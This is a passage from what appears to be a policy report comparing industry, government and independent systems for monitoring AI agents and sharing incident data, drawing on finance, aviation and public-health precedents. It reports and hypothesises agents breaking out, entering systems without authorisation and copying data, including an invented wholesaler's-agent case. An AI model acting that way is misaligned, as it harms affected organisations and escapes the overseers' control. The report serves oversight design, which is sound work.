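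### Speed, expertise and trust

Supporters of an industry exchange can point out that companies can start one without legislation. The alliance published its draft less than three weeks after Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. By comparison, the US government proposed an ISAC for AI in July 2025. The following February, Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that the work was still an "ongoing policy dialogue" and that CISA's Nick Andersen did not know when it would be finished.

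So far, though, the alliance has produced a draft before the government did, but it has not yet produced a working service. Some people in the industry think new bodies are the wrong approach altogether. IT-ISAC, the information technology centre, argues for using existing centres in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress in June that building on relationships people already trust will be faster than creating institutions from scratch (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He was addressing policymakers, but his point applies equally to SAFE.

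Expertise is a better argument for the exchange. The usual system for reporting software flaws is designed for flaws that can be numbered and patched. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, interviewed in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), argues that agent failures often can't be handled this way because they lie in behaviour that varies from one run to the next. Working out what went wrong therefore takes people who build and run agents, and most of them work in industry. Krell expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, since nobody publishes accounts of agents that tested a boundary and failed to cross it.

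The events of 2026 support Krell on this point. SAFE's deadlines would have made little difference to Anthropic, which published its report within a week of finding its first three incidents. They might have hurried Google. Irregular told the laboratories about the faulty test in late July, so a 30-day limit would have expired in late August, about three weeks before Google confirmed its incidents. But the largest gain would have come from a report on what OpenAI's team saw in late May, and someone on the team would have had to recognise it as a near miss and file that report.

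Companies may also be more candid with peers who have similar problems than with an official who can fine them. The Forum argues that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear legal liability, regulatory penalties or a loss of competitive advantage, and that companies will hold back if joining a discussion can trigger a formal duty to report. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" against SAFE and that people wanted to share. But Nvidia helped write the draft, and the laboratories with the most to disclose had not joined.

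People other than peers might also read a report. SAFE offers no safe harbour (a legal rule that would protect members from liability for what they disclose), and TinyFish warns that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the evidence members preserve. Established centres have the same worry. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* quotes the centre's security chief, Errol Weiss, on the legal exposure that keeps companies from discussing sensitive incidents.

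### What members can hide, and who is left out

The most obvious objection to an industry exchange is that its members decide what to report to it. SAFE would hold no telemetry of its own, so it could not check a report against the records or notice that one was missing. A company could classify an embarrassing event as a routine test failure, or leave the exchange. The alliance presents SAFE as a way to learn rather than assign blame, which makes joining more attractive but gives SAFE little power over a member that stays silent.

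An incident usually leaves records with more than one company. If the deployer, the cloud provider and the victim all belong to the exchange, a deployer that stays silent risks having one of the others report the incident. This gives a broad exchange like SAFE an advantage over the Forum, whose members are mostly on the same side of an incident. But the check works only if the deployer has joined and the victim notices something.

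Small companies would gain less from joining SAFE. A firm without security staff will struggle to preserve a full record and file a report within four business days, and Gal-Or and Ghose's model predicts that larger members benefit more. Supporters can answer that small firms can benefit without joining, because members would notify any organisation an agent had affected and SAFE could publish its guidance for everyone. However, a victim outside the exchange would hear only what a member had discovered and chosen to tell it.

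Independent researchers have long had a similar problem. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) observe that many researchers who find a flaw in an AI system don't report it, or tell only one developer when several are affected. They propose a coordination centre that would pass standard reports to everyone concerned. SAFE could do part of this work, since its draft lists independent researchers as members, whereas the Forum's agreement covers only companies.

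The public would have the weakest position. It would see the preliminary reports that members felt able to publish and any general lessons SAFE drew. Government observers could watch the exchange but not control it, and nobody would represent the people whose data an agent had copied unless the governing body reserved seats for them. Defenders can reply that legislators could require reports on serious incidents, as GovAI recommends, and leave near misses to the exchange. This is a reasonable division of labour, but defenders who propose it concede that an industry body can't provide public accountability by itself.

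In the invented case of the wholesaler's agent, SAFE would probably have received nothing during the first week. Provider A did not suspect that its agent's attempts on company C were unauthorised, and C did not know that its visitor was an agent. Suppose that company D, the freight firm, belongs to SAFE and files a report after its employee questions the download on the ninth day. D would have four business days to file, so its report could arrive about two weeks after the theft. SAFE's analysts could then ask cloud B who had rented the machine, B could direct them to A, and A could find the session and warn C. The warning would be late, but C and D would at least learn that they had met the same agent. If A had not joined the exchange, as OpenAI and Anthropic had not when the alliance changed hands, the inquiry might have ended with B.

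## The case for a government-run monitor

Unlike an industry exchange, a government could require OpenAI and Anthropic to take part. It also has secret intelligence about hostile states and criminals, and it answers to voters, at least in principle. But most published proposals are much more limited than a state agency that reads agents' telemetry. They would give officials and companies a place to compare what they know, and leave the raw records where they are. The best evidence on how a larger government system might work comes from finance, where states have for decades required companies to report on their customers.

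### A fusion centre for AI threats

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a fusion centre for AI. The term is common in counterterrorism and means an office that combines information from several agencies. Hersman, a GovAI researcher, once ran the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's office for countering weapons of mass destruction. She is mainly worried about states and other capable groups that might use AI models to develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Her article isn't a response to escaped agents, since it appeared on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in.

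Her argument starts from the different information that AI companies and intelligence agencies have. A company can see that an account is asking worrying questions, but it usually can't tell who is behind the account. An agency may know a great deal about a foreign weapons programme without knowing which AI services the programme's staff use. Companies and the government now improvise when a problem arises, as they did when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

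The centre would circulate threat data from companies and classified sources every day, assess risks, and run classified tests of frontier models. It would also pass on warnings in a crisis and give companies a regular channel for reporting signs of malicious use. Hersman would start with biology, where companies and government have no established way of sharing such information, and leave ordinary cybersecurity incidents to the existing ISACs.

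She would have companies share only material relevant to threats, such as suspicious patterns of behaviour, high-risk prompts and outputs, and evidence of foreign targeting. Companies would keep identifiable user logs and proprietary information. On the scale of four degrees of sharing, this falls between an incident report and a full flagged session. An operator with so little material could warn a company about a known group, but it would be unlikely to discover a pattern that no company had suspected.

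Hersman's model is the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together analysts from several US agencies under legal rules that protect information about Americans. Companies and government would jointly govern the AI version. Firewalls would stop regulators and police from using shared data to punish a contributor, and the centre would have no part in domestic law enforcement or collecting foreign intelligence.

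Hersman acknowledges several practical problems. Clearing private-sector staff is slow, and only US citizens qualify, so most people at an AI company would never see the classified material. Some would get a one-off briefing, and others would read redacted versions. Export-control law also discourages laboratories from sharing technical findings, because sending the wrong one to the wrong person may be an offence. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise accepts that some intelligence may be too sensitive to share because it could reveal sources or methods.

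*After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes using an existing office instead. The White House would make the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US spy agencies, a "federal fusion point for AI risk information". The ODNI would contribute classified intelligence, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, would contribute reports from industry and outside evaluators. The combined information would then go to companies and to CISA and other agencies that defend networks.

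Rosen and Covino also suggest that the ODNI work with industry to set up an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, which is the memo's most relevant idea for agents. The major model and cloud providers would use it to detect and disrupt agents used for attacks. Rosen and Covino compare it to the Global Signal Exchange, a clearing house where companies share signals about online scams. Members of the proposed exchange would together hold records of many agents' model calls and network connections, but not the records of the outside services that the agents use. Rosen and Covino also call for federal standards on agent identifiers and logging requirements for agents in high-stakes uses, both of which a shared monitor would need. But they describe the exchange in only one sentence, and don't explain what the members would send or who could read it.

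### Europe's call for real-time monitoring

European proposals put more weight on the companies that use agents. In *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue that EU law concentrates on checking products before they go on sale. An agent's behaviour changes after approval more than a conventional program's does, because it depends on the tools and data the agent meets. A system that passes an assessment today may therefore be unsafe in another setting a month later.

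They also say that ordinary security tools may miss a misbehaving agent because it already has permission to be inside the system, and because the harm may build up over many sessions, none of which looks suspicious alone. Their remedy includes monitoring agents as they run, logging what they do, limiting their access, and suspending them when their behaviour changes. These duties would fall largely on deployers.

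The plan's shared elements are channels for reporting anomalous behaviour by agents and common categories for failures. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would lead closer coordination among national incident-response teams and industry ISACs. Without this, Csernatoni and Pawlak warn, the EU will struggle to tell isolated malfunctions from the first signs of a broader campaign. The plan is closer to monitoring by each deployer, with a public agency collecting the reports, than to a central control room, though the published summary's call for "a real-time monitoring strategy" could suggest the latter.

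### The White House task force

The US government has moved quickly since the summer but has so far produced very little that is binding. On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It adopted its charter at its first formal meeting in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to design a process for laboratories to report breaches and other incidents, according to Hoefer.

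Michael reported progress on national reporting standards at a meeting on 12 November. The members also discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). The standards would cover safety incidents and cybersecurity information, so they could eventually provide the common form that a shared monitor needs.

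On 3 December the task force and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed on deadlines under an earlier accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports further dates in January for control standards and board reviews. An auditor hired by a company may read that company's logs, but this arrangement is much closer to better monitoring by each provider than to a government monitor.

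The most common criticism of the task force is that it leaves out CISA, the civilian agency that has spent years working with power companies, hospitals and banks on security. Geller (2026) wrote in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the October announcement. A month later, experts told Geller (2026), for *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could have trouble working with critical infrastructure without CISA. However, CISA did co-write the October practices on control incidents.

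Putting CISA in charge might not solve the problem, however. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal to make it the lead agency for the AI industry. But CISA has shrunk under the current administration. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, said in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that it lacked "the bench strength" even to take its usual part in policy discussions. Running a monitor would require far more people than taking part in those discussions.

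### What the law already requires

Some laws already require AI companies to report incidents, and supporters of a government monitor could build on them. The EU's AI Act requires reports for "high-risk" systems (Article 73) and for the most powerful general-purpose models (Article 55). California passed SB 53 in 2025, and New York followed with the RAISE Act, which it later amended to resemble California's law.

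| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | National market surveillance authority | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
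| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public authority in the 24-hour case | 1 January 2026 |
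| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |

The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the *National Law Review* reported that month.

All four triggers are hard to meet. California's law counts loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, which probably explains why state officials judged it below the threshold. The EU's Article 55 is broader, and its voluntary code counts serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, with a five-day deadline.

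None of these laws gives a government a continuous stream of telemetry. The AI Act goes furthest. It requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, generally for at least six months, and lets authorities demand them, but officials do so only after they have a reason to look. California also collects regular summaries of how developers assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, but these don't record what agents did. The AI Act's assessment of effects on fundamental rights is also periodic, which Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* criticizes because agents call for continuous monitoring.

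Legislators could lower the reporting thresholds and include near misses, as GovAI recommends. The experience of banks suggests how many more reports that would produce.

### From a bank's alert to a filing

US law requires banks and many other financial firms to report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. The bank does most of the work. Its software compares each customer's transactions with a set of rules or a statistical model and raises an alert when something looks odd. An analyst checks the alert and usually closes it. If the analyst can't explain the activity, an investigator looks at the customer's history and decides whether the bank knows or suspects that a crime has taken place.

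If a bank finds activity suspicious and the sum meets the threshold, generally $5,000, it writes a suspicious activity report (SAR), a form with a narrative section explaining who did what and why it seemed wrong. The bank must file the report within 30 days of detecting the facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, and must not tell the customer. It keeps the supporting records for five years and gives them to investigators on request. Police and prosecutors from hundreds of agencies search the filed reports in FinCEN's database.

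The suspicious activity report (SAR) system is a working example of a government system that receives flagged cases and leaves the full data stream with the companies. FinCEN received about 4.7 million SARs in the 2024 fiscal year, or nearly 13,000 a day. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that they reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts.

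It's hard to tell how useful the filings are. In the same survey, the median bank heard back from law enforcement about only 4 per cent of its reports. The share that investigators use is presumably higher, because they can use a report without contacting the bank, and the banks have an interest in showing that the system wastes their money. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies in 2020. It estimated that 72 per cent had used reports filed under the same law (SARs and others) in their investigations between 2015 and 2018. But that is a share of investigators, while the banks' figure is a share of reports. Both could be right if investigators rely heavily on a small share of the filings.

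Banks also have a strong incentive to file too many reports. A bank that misses a money launderer may pay a large fine, but it isn't fined for sending a useless report. In 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion to settle charges that included leaving most of its transactions unmonitored for years. The economist Előd Takáts modelled this incentive in a 2011 paper on "crying wolf". In his model, a bank knows more about its customers than the government does, and its reports are useful only if it is selective. If the fines for failing to report are too high, the bank reports nearly everything, and the government can identify criminals no better than it could with no reports.

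Agents could make the problem worse. The automatic first pass of Anthropic's second search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about twice the number of SARs that the US financial sector files in a year. A closer reading reduced them to four incidents. A law that required companies to report everything flagged in the first pass would overwhelm the agency. If companies had to report only what remained after the closer reading, the agency would receive almost nothing and the company would make all the judgements. Much of a reporting law's value therefore depends on the stage at which companies must report, and legislators would have to choose that stage before they knew how good the monitors were.

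### An audit trail for the whole market

The second precedent, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), does collect data continuously. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Orders had passed through many brokers and exchanges, each with its own records, and officials took almost five months to publish their reconstruction of events. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, ordered the exchanges to build CAT, a single database of every order in US shares and options.

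Suppose an investor asks a broker to buy 500 shares. The broker records the order and passes it to another firm. That firm sends it to an exchange, which carries out the trade. The broker, the second firm and the exchange each report their step to the CAT by eight o'clock the next morning, with an accurate timestamp and identifying codes. The CAT then links the steps into one history, from the customer's instruction to the trade, and connects it to a code for the customer. Officials at the SEC and the exchanges can search these histories. The SEC's staff used them, for example, to study the frenzied trading in GameStop shares in early 2021.

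The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) does almost exactly what a pool of agent telemetry would try to do, but with brokers and exchanges in place of deployers, clouds and tool providers. It works technically, handling hundreds of billions of records a day. It also shows that a government need not run such a system itself. The exchanges and FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, own the company that operates the CAT, and a FINRA subsidiary processes the data. The SEC sets the rules and uses the data.

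But the CAT was slow to build. Brokers first reported orders to it in 2020, ten years after the crash, and the full system, including customer information, was ready only in 2024. The exchanges dismissed their first contractor before the system was finished. By 2024 the annual budget was almost $250 million, several times what the SEC had expected in 2016, and that excludes what brokers spend on preparing their reports.

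The industry has fought over who should pay. In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that split the cost among the exchange and the brokers on each side of a trade but let exchanges pass their share on to brokers. A brokers' trade group and the trading firm Citadel Securities sued. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the formula because the SEC had not justified letting brokers bear the entire cost and had relied on an outdated economic analysis. That September, the SEC relaxed several processing requirements to save money.

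Personal data has caused an equally long dispute. The original plan would have put investors' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers in one place, open to as many as 3,000 users. Critics feared both hackers and officials, since the system would record the trades of millions of people who were not suspected of wrongdoing. The SEC gave up the social security numbers and full birth dates in 2020. In 2024, two investors and a non-profit sued in Texas, arguing that the entire data collection effort was an unconstitutional search. In February 2025, the SEC also dropped the requirement to report the names, addresses and birth years of most American investors, so officials who want a name must now ask the broker.

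The CAT can still link orders across firms without holding names, which supporters of a monitor for agents could find somewhat encouraging. But a share order is a short message with standard fields, such as price and quantity. An agent's session may contain a contract, a medical question or a company's source code, and a reviewer often needs to read those contents to judge what the agent was doing, so replacing a name with a code would protect the customer much less. The SEC could also write its rules for a known set of licensed firms, whereas anyone can run an agent on a rented machine.

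### Singapore's narrower design

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, has built a system that collects much less. In April 2024, it launched COSMIC, a platform for banks to share information about possible financial crime, with six large banks. COSMIC covers business customers and three risks: the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

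A bank may not share a customer's details merely because it is curious. The customer must first show a set number of warning signs, and the thresholds rise with the kind of sharing:

- If a customer meets the first threshold, a bank can send a request to another bank that deals with the same customer or transaction.
- If the behaviour is more serious, a bank can provide information to the other bank without waiting for a question.
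- If a bank has reported the customer to the authorities and is ending the relationship, it can place an alert on a list that the other members see.

Sharing was voluntary at launch, although MAS said it planned to require it for higher-risk cases. The regulator owns the platform and can use the information in its supervision. A bank must make its own assessment before it drops a customer whom another bank has flagged, which gives innocent businesses some protection.

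COSMIC addresses a weakness of SARs. In the US, a bank reports mainly to the government, and a customer it rejects may open an account at another bank. US law allows banks to share suspicions with one another but doesn't require it. In Singapore, the second bank can learn of the first bank's concerns while the customer is still moving money. The same arrangement would let a company that encountered a suspicious agent ask the cloud provider or deployer about it, without sending either of them all its other information.

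The thresholds are the weakness. A bank has to notice the warning signs before it can share anything, and someone who spreads the activity thinly enough across banks may stay below the threshold at each one. The criteria also rest on decades of experience with money laundering, and nobody yet has comparable experience with agents, so the first thresholds for agents would be little better than guesses.

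### The wholesaler's agent under four regimes

The AI laws in the table would probably not require a report in the invented case, because nobody was hurt and an assistant that compares prices is not a high-risk system. Company D might have to report the loss of customer records under data-breach law, but only after its employee became suspicious on the ninth day.

A reporting duty modelled on suspicious activity reports (SARs) would help only if provider A's monitor raised an alert and A's staff then found the session suspicious. Even then, A would have 30 days to submit its report, which could be too late to stop the file from leaving D on Wednesday.

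An audit trail would have worked best. By Tuesday morning, the operator would have had Monday's refused sign-ins at company C, linked to a session at A through cloud B's records. An automatic search could have found them a day before the agent entered D. This would have required all four companies to share telemetry about all their customers, and a rule that flagged bursts of refused sign-ins for an analyst to review.

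Under a system like COSMIC, the refused sign-ins might have been enough for C to send B a request on Tuesday. B would have pointed C to A, and A could have paused the agent with only one customer's records shared. But C's staff blocked the address and did not investigate further, so the system would have helped only if they had also changed that habit.

### Compulsion, intelligence and trust

The best argument for a government monitor is that a government can compel companies to take part. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) observed that technical expertise in AI sits in a handful of companies while the government is "playing catch-up", and judged that voluntary sharing would probably not be enough. Events in 2026 support this judgment. Anthropic apparently received no warning through the Frontier Model Forum's voluntary agreement, and SAFE lacks the laboratories it most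 needs. A legal duty would at least put the main companies in the same system, though it would not reach companies outside the country or people who run downloaded models on their own machines.

Access to classified intelligence is a weak argument for a government-run monitor, at least for incidents like the summer's. The agents belonged to well-known American companies, and the missing facts were in those companies' own logs, so secret knowledge of foreign spies would have added nothing. It would matter more in a case like the spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, where an agency might recognise the group or know that it had accounts elsewhere. This supports a fusion centre for deliberate misuse, but not sending that centre records of everything ordinary agents do.

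Trust may be the hardest thing for the government to supply. Hersman wants a centre that keeps its distance from regulators, the police and the collection of foreign intelligence, so that companies can speak freely. The country's intelligence chief and the chairman of the FTC, the main consumer regulator, lead the present task force. CBS News reported in October, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), that the FTC had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI. A lawyer at either company would now think hard before sending the task force a candid account of a near miss.

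A government-run monitor may also not be politically independent. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that staff at the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, which is supposed to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre would be an obvious place for a technical monitor, and companies may wonder where their records would end up.

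Foreign customers have even less reason for confidence. A German manufacturer that uses an American agent has no vote in the United States, and Csernatoni and Pawlak already warn that US security policy shapes the models Europe depends on. If each country ran its own monitor, an agent's records might be spread across several governments, much as they are now spread across several companies. Hersman thinks a joint international centre would take too long to negotiate. She suggests a network of national bodies, which might later include the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) but would not include Germany.

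## The case for an independent operator

A company has reason to hide a near miss, because a regulator could fine the company and rivals could profit from knowing about it. Supporters of an independent operator would remove both reasons by giving the records to a body that can't punish contributors and doesn't compete with them. They argue mainly from precedent. American aviation has worked roughly this way for fifty years. Public health offers two related designs: one removes names from records as they are passed on, and the other keeps records inside the organisation that made them.

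### A pilot's report to NASA

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to describe their errors to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the scheme to NASA, which knew about aviation and had no power to punish anyone.

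The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. For example, a first officer who mishears an instruction and climbs through her assigned altitude can write an account of what happened, with her name and telephone number in a separate part of the form. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, describes the next steps. Specialists screen the report for hazards and alert the people concerned if anything looks critical. Analysts then combine it with other reports of the same event, remove the identifying details, code it by subject and add it to a public database.

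An analyst may call the first officer to clear up a detail before NASA sends the part of the report with her name back to her as proof that she filed. The FAA is not allowed to use the report against her, and it generally waives the penalty for an honest mistake. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and its analysts fully process only some of them.

Unlike an industry exchange, ASRS lets anyone who works in aviation report to NASA without an employer's permission. If AI had a similar service, a member of the OpenAI team that saw agents breaking the rules in late May 2026 could have reported it to an outsider the same day. Confidentiality would be harder to keep than in aviation, though, where any of thousands of pilots could have misheard an altitude. Only a few people at OpenAI could have written that report, and their managers would probably have guessed who did.

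### Pooled flight data

ASRS contains only what somebody noticed and wrote down. Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which the FAA and the airlines started in 2007, also collects data that aircraft and radar record automatically, which makes it the closest precedent for a continuous stream of agent telemetry. NBAA, a trade association for business aviation, describes ASIAS as a joint government and industry programme that the FAA funds and MITRE runs. MITRE is a non-profit that operates research centres for the federal government, so it has no airline of its own to favour.

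The programme began with seven airlines. An audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that by September 2020 it had data from 41, which the FAA said accounted for 99 per cent of airline operations (DOT OIG, 2021). More than 220 operators have now joined, including private and helicopter operators. According to the NTSB report, the programme's data include digital records from more than 32 million flights, radar data from more than 120 million, and hundreds of thousands of written safety reports.

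An airliner might get a warning of high ground as it comes in to land. Its recorder logs altitude, speed, control positions and many other values throughout the flight. The airline downloads the log and sends it to MITRE, which combines it with radar data and any written reports, and removes details that could identify the crew. ASIAS calls the result a "flight story". The airline still owns its data, and no other participant can open it directly.

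MITRE's analysts count the warning with those from other flights. The airline can compare its rate with the industry average, but it can't see any rival's rate. If warnings cluster around one airport, a working group looks into the cause and passes its findings to a joint team of government and industry officials, who can order a full study. The first such study, in 2008, dealt with this kind of warning and led to three new safety measures.

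Participants accepted closer linking of their records gradually, and agreed to link them flight by flight only in 2015, eight years after the programme began. According to the ASIAS history, a 2021 study of faults in the radio signals that guide aircraft to a runway would have been impossible without that step. The history also describes safety measures in 2014 that were based entirely on pooled data, without an accident or incident to prompt them. Supporters of pooled agent records hope for similar preventive measures, although this account is the programme's own.

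### Who may use the flight data

ASIAS may use the data only to find, track and reduce safety problems across the whole system, never to punish. An agreement described in Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* also bars the parties from using the confidential data to measure any one contributor's safety. CANSO, an association of air traffic control organisations, has similar rules for its own data pool. Its *Safety Data Governance* (2024) prohibits using the data for regulatory oversight or for commercial, competitive, punitive or legal purposes, unless the parties agree otherwise.

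The ASIAS executive board, which includes airlines, labour groups, manufacturers and government agencies, authorises the analyses. Under a 2012 agreement, accident investigators at the NTSB may ask only about specific US airline accidents, need the board's approval for each request, and can't publish what they receive without the board's consent.

These limits weaken public oversight. The inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA did not give its own safety inspectors the national trends from ASIAS, which could have improved their work. FAA officials have long defended the secrecy. Clayton Foushee, then head of the agency's audit office, said airlines would not hand over the information without it (The Washington Times, 2013). The FAA still seems to hold this view. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) reported in October on a new order that protects certain safety information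 supplied by industry groups, in order to encourage voluntary reporting.

### The collision over the Potomac

It is hard to measure how many accidents ASIAS has prevented. The industry reported an 83 per cent fall in its fatal accident rate in 2007, but the programme began only that year, so the fall had other causes. The most informative evidence concerns the failure to prevent a collision on 29 January 2025 between an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet near Washington's Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

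In the days and weeks after the collision, ASIAS counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near Reagan National had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 cases they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. ASIAS produced these figures soon after the collision, so a lack of records or computing power had not kept it from finding the danger earlier. Its previous monitoring had combined all the traffic at each airport and had not looked at helicopters separately, so Reagan National did not stand out.

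The NTSB's chair, Homendy (2026), gave Congress a fuller account in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. The programme could have used the data on close encounters but did not actively monitor it. The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, belonged to ASIAS but had no access to that data. The Army did not take part. Helicopter operators often did not know that their aircraft had set off collision alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures as soon as it found out.

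An independent operator also can't make anyone act. Local controllers had proposed moving the helicopter route, and the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* faults the FAA for not following recommendations from controllers and helicopter operators. The NTSB now wants a standard definition of a close encounter, a public database of these encounters, and a process for telling the parties promptly.

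The last of these proposals matters most for agents. In the summer of 2026, two of the organisations that Anthropic's models had entered were as unaware as the helicopter operators. A pool that published only industry averages would have left them unaware. To help victims, the pool's operator would need a way to trace a de-identified record back to the companies involved.

### From the clinic to the national count

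Public health agencies keep patients' names at the local level, where officials need them. When a doctor in the United States suspects measles, state law requires the doctor to report it to the health department, usually within a day. The laboratory that tests the sample files its own report, so the system doesn't depend on the doctor alone.

| Who holds the record | What they do with it | Is the patient identifiable? |
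|---|---|---|
| Doctor and laboratory | Diagnose the disease and report it | Yes |
| Local health department | Interviews the patient and traces contacts | Yes |
| State health department | Checks the case against a standard definition and looks for links between counties | Yes |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Combines the states' figures and publishes national counts | No name or address; age, sex, county and dates remain |

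States voluntarily send the CDC their records on about 120 diseases, which they and the CDC agree on. The system shows that an organisation can follow an outbreak across a country without knowing who is ill, provided somebody closer to the patient knows. It isn't a model of an independent operator, though, because the bodies involved are all part of government.

The system misses many cases. In 2002, Timothy Doyle and two colleagues reviewed three decades of American studies and found that the share of cases reported ranged from 9 to 99 per cent. The share averaged 79 per cent for AIDS, tuberculosis and sexually transmitted infections, which have dedicated programmes, and 49 per cent for everything else. The system is also slow: Ruth Jajosky and Samuel Groseclose calculated in 2004 that the typical delay before a case reached the CDC ranged from 12 days for meningococcal disease to 40 days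 for whooping cough.

When laboratories in Hawaii began sending results electronically in the late 1990s, Paul Effler and colleagues found that health officials received more than twice as many reports, and got them about four days sooner. These studies are old, and electronic reporting is now common. But they suggest that busy people report incompletely even when the law requires them to report, and that an operator would do better to collect a few fields automatically than to wait for a company's staff to fill in a form.

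### Sending the question to the data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a different design to monitor medicines for side effects. Its Sentinel system, which began as a pilot in 2009, covers the insurance and medical records of more than 100 million people. Insurers and health systems keep these records on their own machines, in a common format, instead of handing them over to the FDA.

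Suppose the FDA wants to know whether a new drug causes bleeding. Sentinel's coordinating centre, at the non-profit Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute, writes a program that picks out new users of the drug and counts how many went to hospital with a bleed. It sends the program to each insurer, which runs it, checks the result and returns a table of counts. The centre then adds the tables together. This is a federated query, in which each data holder runs the analysis on its own data and shares only the results.

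After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, doctors sent in many reports of serious bleeding. The FDA needed to know whether the drug was riskier than its alternatives. Reports can't show this, because they leave out patients who took the drug without trouble, and because doctors report more about new drugs than old ones. The FDA's Sentinel system could count all the users. In 2012, after a quick count, the FDA announced that new users of dabigatran did not appear to bleed more often than new users of warfarin, the standard treatment. A later study of Medicare patients, which adjusted better for differences between the patients taking each drug, found fewer strokes and deaths with dabigatran but more bleeding in the stomach and intestines, which the quick count had missed.

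A similar system for agents would let an operator ask every provider how many sessions showed a certain pattern, without reading any customer's conversations. Very small counts can still reveal something about a customer, though statistical methods can limit this risk. Linking records across companies is a bigger problem. If a patient changes insurer, a Sentinel query normally treats the two halves of the medical history as two people. Similarly, a federated query could not connect a session at one provider with a refused sign-in at another company unless both records carried the same agent identifier. Providers would also have to agree on a common format before anyone could write a query, which was easier for insurers because they already used standard billing codes.

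### Applying the public-health model to AI

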